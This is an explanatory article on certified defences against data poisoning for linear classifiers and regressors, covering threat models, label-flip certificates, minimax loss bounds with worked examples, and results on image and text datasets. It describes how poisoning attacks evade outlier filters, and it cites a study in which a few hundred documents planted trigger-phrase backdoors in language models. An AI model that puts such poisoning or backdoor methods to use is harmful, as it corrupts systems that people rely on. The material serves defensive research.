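# Certified defences against data poisoning for linear models

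## What does a certificate against data poisoning promise?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, alters or removes some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Systems that collect their data from the public are easy targets, since anyone with a user account can send mislabelled mail to a spam filter or post false reviews on a shop's site. A certificate against data poisoning is a proved limit on what any attacker can achieve within a stated budget, such as adding 3% more training points or changing ten labels.

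Much of the work on such proofs concerns linear models, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the average loss of a linear classifier that discards outliers before training. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives, for each prediction, a number of training labels that an attacker could change without altering that prediction.

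These guarantees also apply to a linear layer trained on features from a frozen neural network, a common way to build a classifier with little compute. Poisoning may take less effort than researchers had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although 100 were not. No certificate for a linear model covers the pretraining of a language model, and the experiments left open whether such backdoors survive later safety training.

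### How a prediction depends on the training labels

A linear model has one weight per feature. For features x and weights θ, the score is ⟨θ,x⟩, the sum of each feature times its weight. In regression, the score is the prediction. In binary classification, the predicted class depends on which side of a threshold the score falls.

Training means choosing the weights that minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The squared loss of a point is (y − ⟨θ,x⟩)². The hinge loss, which the support vector machine (SVM) minimises, is max(0, 1 − y⟨θ,x⟩) for labels −1 and +1. It is zero when the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. For example, a point with label +1 has loss 0.7 at a score of 0.3 and loss 3 at a score of −2.

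Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared losses plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² on large weights. Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels as a vector y. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The score of a test point x is then xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, and collecting everything except the labels into one vector gives

score = αᵀy, with α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x.

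A ridge prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels, αᵀy. The entry αᵢ is the i-th label's weight in this particular prediction, and α depends only on the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this identity with labels 0 and 1, predicting class 1 when αᵀy is at least 1/2. They point out that for two classes, squared loss is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier, and works well in practice.

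In an example with seven training points and a single feature, the squared features add up to 70. With λ = 30 and a test point x = 8, each αᵢ is 8xᵢ/(70 + 30) = 8xᵢ/100.

| Feature xᵢ | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label yᵢ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight αᵢ | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The score is 1.28, which is above 1/2. Changing the first label to 0 lowers it to 0.80, while changing the last label to 1 lowers it only to 1.12. An attacker who can change only labels has a limited effect, whose size can be calculated from the weights.

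### Why an undefended model has no limit

An attacker who may add points freely faces no such limit. Ten points at (1, 1) give a least-squares line through the origin with slope Σxy/Σx² = 10/10 = 1. Adding one point at (1, 111) raises the slope to 121/11 = 11. If the added point is at (1, v), the slope is (10 + v)/11, so the attacker can produce any slope by choosing v. A ridge penalty only enlarges the denominator. With λ = 1 the slope is 121/12, about 10.1, and the attacker can raise v to make up the difference. More clean data does not help either, since with a thousand clean points at (1, 1), setting v = 10,011 again gives a slope of 11.

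An attacker cannot give a class label an extreme value, but can give a feature one. Suppose an SVM with a single weight θ is trained on ten points at x = 1 with label +1. Any θ of 1 or more gives zero hinge loss. If the attacker adds one point at x = 20 with label −1, the total loss between θ = −0.05 and θ = 1 is 10(1 − θ) + (1 + 20θ) = 11 + 10θ. The loss rises again below −0.05, so the minimum lies at θ = −0.05. The weight has changed sign, and the model misclassifies all ten original points. Steinhardt and colleagues have their defender filter the data before training because a single point can in some cases change an undefended model arbitrarily.

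### What the attacker may do, want and know

Every certificate holds for one threat model, a description of the attacker's powers. The main ones for training data are these.

| The attacker may | Budget | What the attacker cannot touch |
|---|---|---|
| add points | ε, as a fraction of the n clean points | every clean point |
| remove points | k points | the remaining points |
| replace points | k points | the other points and the size of the dataset |
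| flip labels | k labels | all features |
| make bounded changes | k points, each by at most Δ in its features and ν in its label | the other points |

Steinhardt and colleagues argue that the first of these is the realistic case for systems that constantly gather new reviews, feedback or insurance claims, because altering stored records would require breaking into the system. Label flips are realistic where labels come from outside sources. Setting ν = 0 in the last row describes a clean-label attack, in which every tampered point keeps its label. For replacement, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) requires the substitute points to lie in a bounded region, though it may be as large as the whole range of possible inputs.

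A label flip is a replacement that keeps the features, so a guarantee against k replacements also covers k flips. The reverse is not true, and a guarantee against added points does not cover flips of existing labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their label guarantee also covers clean-label attacks, since shifting an image until it no longer matches its label is equivalent to mislabelling the shifted image. But shifting the image changes X, and therefore α, so the guarantee compares the model with one trained on the shifted image under its proper label, not with one trained on the original image.

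Attackers also differ in their aims. An availability attack, or untargeted attack, tries to lower overall accuracy. A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one or a few inputs, such as the attacker's own loan application, without affecting the rest. A backdoor attack plants a pattern in the training data so that inputs carrying the same pattern get the wrong answer. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. A certificate therefore covers backdoors only if its proof also lets the attacker alter the test input.

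Researchers usually assume the most knowledgeable attacker, one who knows the clean training data, the learning algorithm and the defence. NIST calls this the white-box setting and explains that researchers analyse it to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Steinhardt and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs, the nineteenth-century cryptographer who argued that security should not rest on secrecy, and add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. A certificate proved under this assumption also holds against attackers who know less, because the proof covers every dataset that the budget allows and they too must pick one of those. However, the proved limit may be far above the damage a poorly informed attacker would cause.

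Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, assume a weaker attacker, who knows that the victim will fit a linear classifier but doesn't know the loss or the training procedure. They look for the smallest number of label changes that would allow a linear classifier to fit all the poisoned labels and also assign the test point the attacker's chosen class. For one handwritten 0 in a dataset of thousands of digits, changing two training labels was enough to allow a classifier to label it a 4. This number depends on the dataset, not on a particular trained model. An SVM or ridge model that misclassifies some training points can change its prediction for the test point after fewer label changes.

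### Why surviving known attacks is not a guarantee

Before these proofs, the natural way to judge a defence was to run the known attacks against it, but such tests can only reveal weaknesses. If an attack pushes the error to 24%, the worst case is at least 24%. A failed attack puts no limit on the worst case, because the attacker has an almost unlimited choice of other datasets.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) found that many attacks from the literature were ineffective against a broad range of filters, including anomaly detectors based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular-value decomposition. It then introduced three new attacks designed to evade these filters. With 3% added data, the new attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film-review dataset.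 A defender who had tested only the older attacks would have judged the filters safe. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) says that defending against one attack at a time leads to an "arms race", in which even the latest defence carries no guarantee.

A certificate gives an upper bound on W, the greatest damage that any dataset within the attacker's budget can cause. Any attack that someone actually carries out gives a lower bound on W. When the two bounds are close, both the attack and the certificate are nearly as good as they can be. If the gap is large, either the certificate is loose or nobody has found the best attack yet, and the gap alone does not show which.

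### Limits on loss and limits on changes

Certificates for linear models come in two forms. A loss certificate guarantees that, for a fixed budget of εn added points, the average loss stays below U whatever points the attacker adds. Because the hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified point, a bound on average hinge loss also bounds the fraction of misclassified points. If U is 0.08, at most 8% of points are misclassified. The certificate doesn't identify which points these are, and the attacker may well choose them. For loss on new test data, the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues is also approximate, since it assumes that training and test loss are close and that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data.

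A pointwise certificate guarantees that the model's prediction for a given input x stays the same under any r changes to the training set, so an attacker would need more than r changes to alter it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this form is preferable when a model decides who gets a loan or parole, because a guarantee about the whole population does not protect each applicant. A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate proves only that it is stable. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test points that the model both classifies correctly and certifies for a given number of changes. This measure allows for a different attack on every test point, so it can understate the model's accuracy under any single poisoned dataset.

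The two forms also differ in the data they start from. The loss bound of Steinhardt and colleagues starts from clean data, so it suits a developer who has a trusted dataset and wants to know how much harm future contributions could do. The method of Rosenfeld and colleagues starts from a training set that may already be poisoned. If the certificate holds for r label flips and the attacker made at most r, the clean labels are within r flips of the given ones, so training on them would have produced the same prediction. The defender doesn't need to know which labels are false, but must assume a limit on how many could be, and no certificate can check that assumption.

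A method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it never misses a guarantee that holds. In the seven-point example, each flip lowers the score by the size of its αᵢ, so the attacker does best by flipping the labels with the largest weights. The score falls from 1.28 to 0.80, then to 0.56, then to 0.32. The prediction survives any two flips, but some set of three changes it, so a sound and complete method certifies exactly two flips. A cruder method might assume that every flip lowers the score by the largest weight, 0.48. It would calculate a score of 0.32 after two flips and certify only one. That guarantee is true, but the method misses the guarantee for two flips, so it is sound but incomplete. A method that used the average weight, about 0.23, would calculate a score of 0.59 after three flips and certify three. That guarantee is false, so the method is unsound and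 its output is not a certificate.

A certificate must be sound, but making it complete as well usually takes more computing time. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) achieve both for small linear models by putting the poisoning, every training step and the final evaluation into one optimisation problem. Methods that scale to larger problems tend to overestimate what the attacker can do, sometimes by so much that the guarantee is true but useless.

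### Two misleading labels in later papers

Recent papers often summarise this work only briefly. For example, Sosnin and colleagues (2026) state that linear models have bounds for "gradient-based and ℓ2 perturbation attacks", citing Rosenfeld and colleagues and Steinhardt and colleagues. Taken literally, the phrase describes two narrow families of attack, and neither matches what the original proofs cover.

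The second term refers to the work on flipped labels. Sosnin and colleagues describe it more fully in their earlier paper as ℓ2 perturbations on training labels, which suggests small numerical changes measured by Euclidean distance. The certificate of Rosenfeld and colleagues counts whole flips. When labels are 0 or 1, each flip changes one entry of the label vector by exactly 1, so r flips move the vector by √(1² + … + 1²) = √r. Nine flips are therefore an ℓ2 distance of 3, but the distance depends on how labels are coded, and with labels −1 and +1 it would be 6. The proof does not cover fractional changes to labels because it compares pairs of 0/1 label vectors.

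"Gradient-based" is the more serious distortion, because gradient-based attacks are a real family of algorithms that search for harmful training points by following derivatives. A bound against those alone would be another defence against known attacks. The earlier paper by Sosnin and colleagues also describes the result too narrowly, crediting the 2017 work with upper bounds for linear models trained by gradient descent. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the effect of any εn added points, however the attacker found them, on a defender who minimises the loss over whatever passes the filter. Gradients are used only to compute the bound, through an online learning algorithm that alternates between finding the worst point for the current weights and adjusting the weights in response. The bound is the same whichever solver the defender uses to reach the minimum.

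## How can the worst loss of a filtered linear classifier be bounded?

In Steinhardt and colleagues' analysis, the attacker may add any εn points to the n clean training points. The defender discards every point outside a feasible set F, then chooses the weights θ that minimise the total loss on the remaining points, subject to a size limit ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ.

The bound comes from replacing the loss on new data with a quantity that is at least roughly as large and that a computer can maximise over all attacks at once.

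### Filters built around the class means

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average feature vectors of the two classes. For a point with label y, write μ_y for the mean of its own class and μ₋y for the mean of the other. The sphere filter keeps the point (x, y) if it lies close enough to its class mean:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.

The slab filter looks only at the direction that separates the classes. It keeps the point if

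|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋y⟩| ≤ s_y.

The inner product equals the point's displacement along the line between the means, multiplied by the distance between the means. With means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), that distance is 4, so a threshold of s_y = 6 allows a displacement of up to 1.5. A point at (−1, 0) with label +1 passes a sphere filter of radius 3 but fails this slab filter, because its displacement is 3.

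Neither filter is enough alone, so Steinhardt and colleagues use both. The slab filter only limits displacement along the line between the class means, so it would keep a point at (2, 1000). The sphere filter allows large displacements when there are many features. Suppose each of 100 features has variance 1 within a class. A typical clean point then lies about 10 units from its class mean, so the radius must be about 10 to keep even half of the clean data. An attacker can place a point 10 units from its class mean, directly toward the other class mean. If the means are 4 apart, the point lands 6 units beyond the other mean. A slab threshold of 8 would reduce the permitted displacement in that direction to 2 and still keep about 95% of normally distributed clean points.

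This is an oracle filter because its formulas use the true means. No real defender knows these, but the analysis is still useful because if an attacker can poison a dataset despite an oracle filter, a filter that has to estimate the means will probably also fail to protect it. The defender in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) approximates an oracle by building both filters from an initial clean dataset that the attacker cannot corrupt. The derivation below assumes only that F stays the same whatever the attacker adds, so it also covers a rule such as accepting only documents made up of approved words. It does not directly apply when the means are computed from the poisoned data, since the attacker could then shift the filter.

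### From test loss to the minimax loss

Let C be the clean dataset, P the added points that pass the filter, and L(θ; S) the total loss of weights θ on a set S. The defender trains a model, θ̂, on P and the clean points that pass the filter. The argument also uses a hypothetical model, θ̃, trained on P and all of C. The bound follows from a chain of replacements.

| Quantity | Relation to the row above |
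|---|---|
| Test loss of θ̂ | – |
| (1/n) L(θ̂; C) | approximately equal: clean training loss replaces test loss |
| (1/n) L(θ̂; C ∪ P) | never smaller: the poisoned points contribute their own losses, which cannot be negative |
| (1/n) L(θ̃; C ∪ P) | approximately equal: the learner keeps all clean points despite the filter |
| M = max over P ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; C ∪ P) | never smaller: the worst possible P replaces the attacker's actual choice |

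The minimum over θ appears in the last row because θ̃ is defined as the model with the lowest total loss on C ∪ P. M is the minimax loss, the largest training loss an attacker can force on a learner who fits the combined data as well as possible.

Adding the poisoned points' own losses makes the problem tractable, even though the defender doesn't care how well the model fits those points. In the original problem, the attacker wants a high loss on C while the learner minimises the loss on C ∪ P, so the attacker must predict how retraining on each candidate P would change the model. In M, the attacker maximises the same quantity that the learner minimises. Koh and colleagues describe this as turning a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another, into a saddle-point problem that gradient descent can solve.

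### Letting the attacker choose last

In M, the attacker chooses P first and the learner responds. Suppose instead that the learner has to commit to θ first. The attacker now has more information and cannot do worse, so

M ≤ min over θ of max over P ⊆ F of (1/n) L(θ; C ∪ P).

The inner maximisation is now simple. With θ fixed, each poisoned point contributes its own loss and has no effect on the loss of any other. The attacker therefore does best by finding the single feasible point with the highest loss and adding it εn times. Dividing εn copies by n leaves a factor of ε:

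U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; C) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

The bound U(θ) is the clean loss plus ε times the worst loss on any point in the feasible set F. Since M ≤ U(θ) for every θ, the defender can look for the θ that gives the lowest bound. If the loss is convex in θ, so is U, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. This holds whatever the shape of F, even if F is a set of separate points.

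Repeating one point is the best attack on fixed weights, but a learner who retrains would change the weights in response. An attacker who wants to steer the retrained model to particular weights may need to place poisoned points at two locations. Koh and colleagues proved that two locations, one per class, are always enough for a two-class SVM or logistic regression if the feasible points of each class form a convex set. If fractional copies of a point are allowed, such an attack can reach any weights that another attack can, with no more poisoned points.

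To compute U, the defender must find the worst feasible point. The hinge loss rises as y⟨θ, x⟩ falls, so this means minimising a linear function over F. With only a sphere filter, the answer is to start at the class mean and move the full radius in the harmful direction. The worst loss for class y is then

max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ‖).

Adding the slab filter turns this into a small quadratic program for each label. Text features are whole-number word counts, but the defender can drop the whole-number requirement. That only enlarges F, so U remains a valid bound, though it may be higher.

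Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, derive a related bound for whole data distributions. They evaluate it at the weights that are best for clean data, and replace the worst feasible loss with a larger value based on the width of the feasible set in the direction of those weights. A narrow feasible set and well-separated classes both lower the bound, which helps explain why some datasets are harder to poison. They note that other weights may give a lower bound.

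### A case with one feature

Suppose half the clean points sit at x = 2 with label +1 and half at x = −2 with label −1. The model has one weight θ and no intercept, and the sphere filter has radius 3. A poisoned point with label +1 can then lie anywhere from −1 to 5. For θ ≥ 0, the worst choice is x = −1, with loss 1 + θ. By symmetry, x = 1 with label −1 is equally bad. Each clean point has loss max(0, 1 − 2θ), so

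U(θ) = max(0, 1 − 2θ) + ε(1 + θ).

From θ = 0 to θ = 1/2, the first term falls at a rate of 2 while the second rises at a rate of only ε. Beyond 1/2, only the second term changes, and it rises. Negative weights make both terms larger. The minimum is therefore at θ = 1/2, where U = 1.5ε. For ε = 0.3, the bound is 0.45.

With a radius of 1, a poisoned point with label +1 must lie between 1 and 3, so its loss is at most max(0, 1 − θ). At θ = 1, both this maximum and the clean loss are zero, so the bound is zero for every ε.

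The bound from Suya and colleagues is higher in the radius-3 case. The feasible points of both classes together span −5 to 5, a width of 10. Multiplying this width by θ = 1/2 gives 5, so the bound is 0.3 × (1 + 5) = 1.8.

### The algorithm

Real datasets have thousands of features, so Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U numerically. Their Algorithm 1 starts with weights θ = 0, a running total z = 0, and a scale κ = 1/η, where η is a chosen step size. It then repeats the following steps εn times.

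1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current θ, and add it to the attack set.
2. Compute U(θ), and record it if it is the lowest value so far.
3. Compute the gradient g of (1/n) L(θ; C) plus ε times the loss of the new point.
4. Subtract g from z. Raise κ to ‖z‖/ρ if it is below that value. Set θ = z/κ.

Raising κ in the last step keeps the weights within the limit ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ. The algorithm returns the εn points it has collected and the lowest recorded value of U, called U\*, which is an upper bound on M. The points form a real attack, so the training loss they cause is a lower bound on M.

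The radius-3 example uses n = 10, ε = 0.3, η = 0.25 and ρ = 1, and the algorithm runs for three rounds. When several points tie for the highest loss, the algorithm chooses x = −1 with label +1.

| Round | θ | U(θ) | g | z after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.300 | −1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.578 | −1.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.555 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

The upper bound after three rounds is 0.555. The attack consists of three points at −1 with label +1, and a learner retrained on them reaches a training loss of 0.45 at θ = 1/2, so M lies between 0.45 and 0.555. The earlier calculation showed that U(1/2) = 0.45, so M is exactly 0.45, and more rounds would have brought the upper bound closer to it.

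### Why the two bounds converge

The upper bound exceeds the attack's training loss by at most the algorithm's average regret. In online learning, a learner makes a series of choices and incurs a loss after each one. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight.

Let θ_t be the weights at the start of round t, and (x_t, y_t) the worst point for those weights. The loss in that round is the function

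f_t(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; C) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t),

and after T rounds

Regret(T) = Σ f_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ f_t(θ).

Because (x_t, y_t) is the worst feasible point for θ_t, f_t(θ_t) equals U(θ_t). Dividing both terms by T therefore makes the first term the average of the U(θ_t) values, which is at least the smallest of them, U\*.

The second term becomes

min over θ of [(1/n) L(θ; C) + (ε/T) Σ ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t)].

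The algorithm runs for T = εn rounds, so ε/T = 1/n. The expression in brackets is then (1/n) L(θ; C ∪ P), where P is the attack that the algorithm has built. Its minimum, A, is the training loss of a learner retrained on that attack. Together, the two terms give

U\* − A ≤ Regret(T)/T.

A is the value for one particular attack and M is the value for the worst one, so A ≤ M ≤ U\*. In the example, the regret is 1.300 + 0.578 + 0.555 − 3 × 0.45 ≈ 1.08, or 0.36 per round. The actual gap of 0.105 is well within that.

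Steinhardt and colleagues state the following regret bound for their algorithm, where κ_t is the scale in round t:

Regret(T) ≤ ρ²/(2η) + Σ ‖g_t‖²/(2κ_t).

If no gradient is longer than G, the second term is at most ηTG²/2, because κ_t is never below 1/η. Choosing η = ρ/(G√T) makes the whole bound ρG√T, so the average regret is at most ρG/√T, which gives a general rate of O(1/√T). In many cases the weights keep reaching the limit ρ, and κ_t has to grow in proportion to t. The sum then grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about log T, and the average regret falls faster, at O(log T / T).

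T is the number of poisoned points, so the guarantee is weakest for small attacks on small datasets. With 1,000 clean points and ε = 0.03, T is 30 and the general limit is 0.18ρG. With 100,000 clean points and the same ε, the limit is 0.018ρG. The defender can compare U\* and A directly, and often finds that the gap is smaller than the theoretical limit.

This convergence means that letting the attacker choose last barely loosens the bound when the loss is convex and the filter is fixed. Exchanging the minimum and maximum in this way can loosen the bound more in other settings. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies learned indexes, which are database structures that use a fitted line to predict where a record is stored. It attributes the looseness of its upper bound both to this exchange and to the assumption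 that the attacker may add the same key more than once.

### Where the bound is loose

The regret proof concerns M, but the defender wants to know the loss on clean data. In the radius-3 example, M is 0.45 even though no attack can damage the model. Whenever θ is below 1/2, the clean points pull it up with a force of 2, while the poisoned points can pull it down with a force of at most 0.3 × 1. Every attack therefore leaves θ at 1/2 or above, where all clean points have zero loss. The bound of 0.45 comes entirely from the poisoned points, whose losses of 1.5 each are multiplied by 0.3.

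Changing the radius shows when this slack disappears. The table again uses ε = 0.3 and ρ = 1.

| Sphere radius | Bound (lowest U) | Worst clean loss that an attack can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

At radius 10, the attacker can place points far enough away to overpower the clean data. Three points at x = −6.7 with label +1 pull θ down with a force of 0.3 × 6.7 = 2.01, slightly more than the clean data's 2. The weight settles at about −0.149, where the poisoned points have zero loss and every clean point is misclassified with a loss of about 1.299. Moving the three points towards −6⅔ brings the clean loss arbitrarily close to 1.30.

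The bound grows steadily with the radius, but the true damage stays at zero until the attack can outweigh the clean data, and then jumps. Suya and colleagues found a similar jump when they worked out the exact worst case for two overlapping classes. Their data has one feature, normally distributed within each class, and their classifier has a weight of either 1 or −1 and an adjustable threshold. The attacker can place points with either label anywhere between −u and u. The best attack puts all its points labelled +1 at −u and all those labelled −1 at u. For class means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, the error without poisoning is 2.3%. With ε = 0.3, their formula gives a worst error of about 12% when u is below about 8.7, and about 98% when u is above that.

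Steinhardt and colleagues point out that including the poisoned points' losses loosens the bound only slightly when the model fits those points well. Koh and colleagues explain why the model often fits them badly when ε is small. If no model fits both the clean data and a few poisoned points, the learner gets the lowest total loss by fitting the clean data and accepting a high loss on the poisoned points. The attack then raises M without making the model much worse on clean data. Koh and colleagues' improved attack first chooses target weights with a high test error, then adds only points that those weights fit well. This attack does more harm, but it cannot give an upper bound because it leaves out some of the attacker's options.

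The direct way to remove the slack is to maximise the clean loss, which is the bilevel problem that M was designed to avoid. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, do this for logistic regression with a ridge penalty, no filter, and poisoned points with fixed labels. They replace the learner's training with the condition that the gradient of the training objective is zero, and rearrange the problem so that the only non-convex parts are products of two bounded variables. A global solver can then divide the ranges of those variables into smaller pieces and prove an upper limit on each piece. These limits apply only to the loss on the clean training points. On eight datasets, their formulation gave much better upper limits within a fixed time, although proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult.

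### What the certificate rests on

Replacing test loss with clean training loss requires the two to be close for every model that the attacker could induce. Closeness for one model chosen in advance would not be enough, because the attacker sees the training data and could steer the learner towards weights that happen to fit it unusually well. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore use a uniform-convergence result, which covers all weights with ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ at once. Suppose the clean points are independent draws from the same distribution as the test data, no feature vector is longer than R, and the loss never changes faster than the score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between clean training loss and test loss is then at most

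ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))).

The formula comes from Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari's *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, which states it only as an upper limit on test loss, as a certificate requires. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.035ρR. This is small when ρR = 1, but when ρR = 10 it is 0.35, far more than a bound on M of, say, 0.1. A defender can shrink it by lowering ρ, but M may then rise because the learner has fewer models to choose from. In the radius-1 example, the bound on M is zero for ρ = 1, but 0.15 for ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3.

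Assuming that the filter keeps all clean points can also make the bound too low. Since θ̃ has the lowest possible loss on C ∪ P, the real model θ̂ cannot do better there. But θ̂ is at least as good as θ̃ on the points that pass the filter, so the total error is at most the extra loss of θ̂ on the clean points that the filter removed. If the filter discards 5% of the clean data and θ̂'s average loss on those points is 2 higher than θ̃'s, M may be too low by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Steinhardt and colleagues give thresholds that remove 30% of the data as an example, in which case an average difference of 0.5 could make M too low by 0.15. A defender with a fixed filter could avoid the approximation by computing U with only the clean points that pass the filter, but the result would then apply only to test points that the filter would keep.

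The loss must be convex because the argument assumes that the learner finds the true minimum. With a non-convex loss, an attacker might cause training to stop at a local minimum whose loss is higher than M. Algorithm 1 could still generate candidate attacks, but U\* would no longer be an upper bound. A linear layer on frozen neural-network features meets the requirement, since its loss is convex in the weights that training changes. The filters then operate on the features. If no real image could produce some of the feature vectors that F allows, the bound is still valid but higher than necessary.

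Computing the certificate requires clean data, so someone who is training on data from the public cannot compute it for the model they are about to deploy. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer the method as a way to assess defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. For instance, the developer of an image classifier could compute the bound on several known image datasets and use the results to choose a filter, assuming that the data collected later will be similar.

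## How much damage do the bounds allow on real datasets?

Steinhardt and colleagues computed their bound for linear SVMs on two image datasets and two text datasets. On the image datasets, the certified error stays at or below 10% even when the attacker adds points equal to 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, an attack that added only 3% nearly doubled the error.

### The datasets and the filter

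| Dataset | Task | Clean training points | Features | Test error without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 pixels | 1% |
| Dogfish | photo of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 neural-network features | 1% |
| Enron | spam or ordinary email | 4,137 | 5,166 words | 3% |
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 25,000 | 89,527 words | 12% |

The Dogfish features come from Inception-v3, an image network trained beforehand, so this experiment tests a linear layer on frozen features.

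Every added point had to pass the oracle sphere and slab filters, with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data. Each filter therefore discards 30% of the clean points, and together they discard 30% to 60%, depending on how many points fail both. Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the worst feasible points with the modelling tools CVXPY and YALMIP and the solvers SeDuMi and Gurobi.

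At ε = 0.3, the attacker adds about 3,900 points to the 13,007 digits, so about 23% of the combined data is poison.

### On images, the attack nearly reaches the bound

At ε = 0.3, the certified error is at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. None of the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues ran raised the test error above 4% on either dataset.

The points collected by Algorithm 1 produced a training loss equal to the upper bound, as the regret argument predicts for a fixed filter. Except at small ε, the model fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so their losses added little to the bound. Steinhardt and colleagues think this happened because the model could fit any point that passed the filter without fitting the clean data much worse. Part of the remaining gap between 4% and the certified figures arises because the hinge loss is also positive for correctly classified points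 whose scores are below 1.

Algorithm 1 did more damage than two simpler attacks, and put most of its poisoned points close to a single spot on the edge of the feasible set. The first simpler attack used gradient descent to move the poisoned points in directions that raised the test loss, and seemed to get stuck in poor local solutions. The second copied clean points, flipped their labels and kept the copies that passed the filter. It was too weak, perhaps because a flipped copy lies near the mean of the wrong class, where a filter is likely to catch it if the classes are far apart.

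The 7% and 10% figures depend on the two approximations behind the minimax loss, and neither is negligible here. With δ = 0.01, the limit on the difference between training and test loss is about 0.031ρR for MNIST-1-7 and 0.083ρR for Dogfish. Even if ρR is only 1, the Dogfish limit is almost as large as the certified error. The bound also assumes that removing outliers barely changes the model, but the filter removes at least 30% of the clean data. On the other hand, Steinhardt and colleagues ignored the rule that pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so their feasible set contains impossible images, which can only raise the bound.

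A certificate for a strict filter does not carry over to a looser one. Koh and colleagues later raised the Dogfish error from 1% to 8% with ε = 0.03, a tenth of the earlier budget. Their filters were looser, discarding only 5% of each class. They also computed the class means from the poisoned data, but found that 3% poison moved these means very little, so the looser thresholds and a stronger attack are more likely explanations for the greater damage.

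### Text must have whole-number word counts

A text classifier of this kind represents each document by how often each word occurs. A document can't contain a word 0.3 times, so a valid poisoned point needs whole-number counts. This turns the search for the worst point into an integer quadratic program, which can take far longer to solve.

For the upper bound, Steinhardt and colleagues dropped the whole-number requirement, which keeps the bound valid because it only enlarges the feasible set. An actual attack needs real documents, so on Enron they used Gurobi to look for good whole-number solutions. IMDB was too large even for an approximate search, so they allowed fractions when solving the problem and then rounded the answer at random.

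Random rounding turns a count of 0.25 into 1 with probability 0.25 and into 0 otherwise. The expected count stays the same, but the point usually moves away from the class mean. Suppose the class mean is zero and a poisoned point has 100 words with a count of 0.25 each. Its distance from the mean is √(100 × 0.0625) = 2.5. After rounding, about 25 words have a count of 1, so its distance is about √25 = 5. A sphere filter of radius 3 would accept the fractional point and discard the rounded one.

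According to Koh and colleagues, the 2017 attack allowed for this by searching inside a smaller sphere than the filter's, which weakened the attack somewhat. Their own attacks instead limit the expected squared distance after rounding. For a count between 0 and 1, the expected square after rounding equals the count, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. For larger counts, it follows straight lines between the squares of neighbouring whole numbers. The attacker can therefore write the limit as a set of linear constraints. In the example, the expected squared distance is 100 × 0.25 = 25, above the permitted 3² = 9, so the search would reject the point before rounding it. On Enron, this change alone raised the test error caused by one attack by a few percentage points.

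The weaker 2017 method still raised the IMDB test error from 12% to 23%, even against an oracle filter, by adding 750 reviews to 25,000 (ε = 0.03). Flipping labels again failed, and the gradient attack did not apply to whole-number features.

On both text datasets, a wide gap remained between the attack and the upper bound. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute it to the bound allowing documents with fractional word counts and to the attack using approximate methods to find real documents. Koh and colleagues later ran stronger attacks on both datasets, and their results suggest that weak attacks explain part of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because their looser filters also gave the attacker more room.

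### Separated classes and irrelevant features

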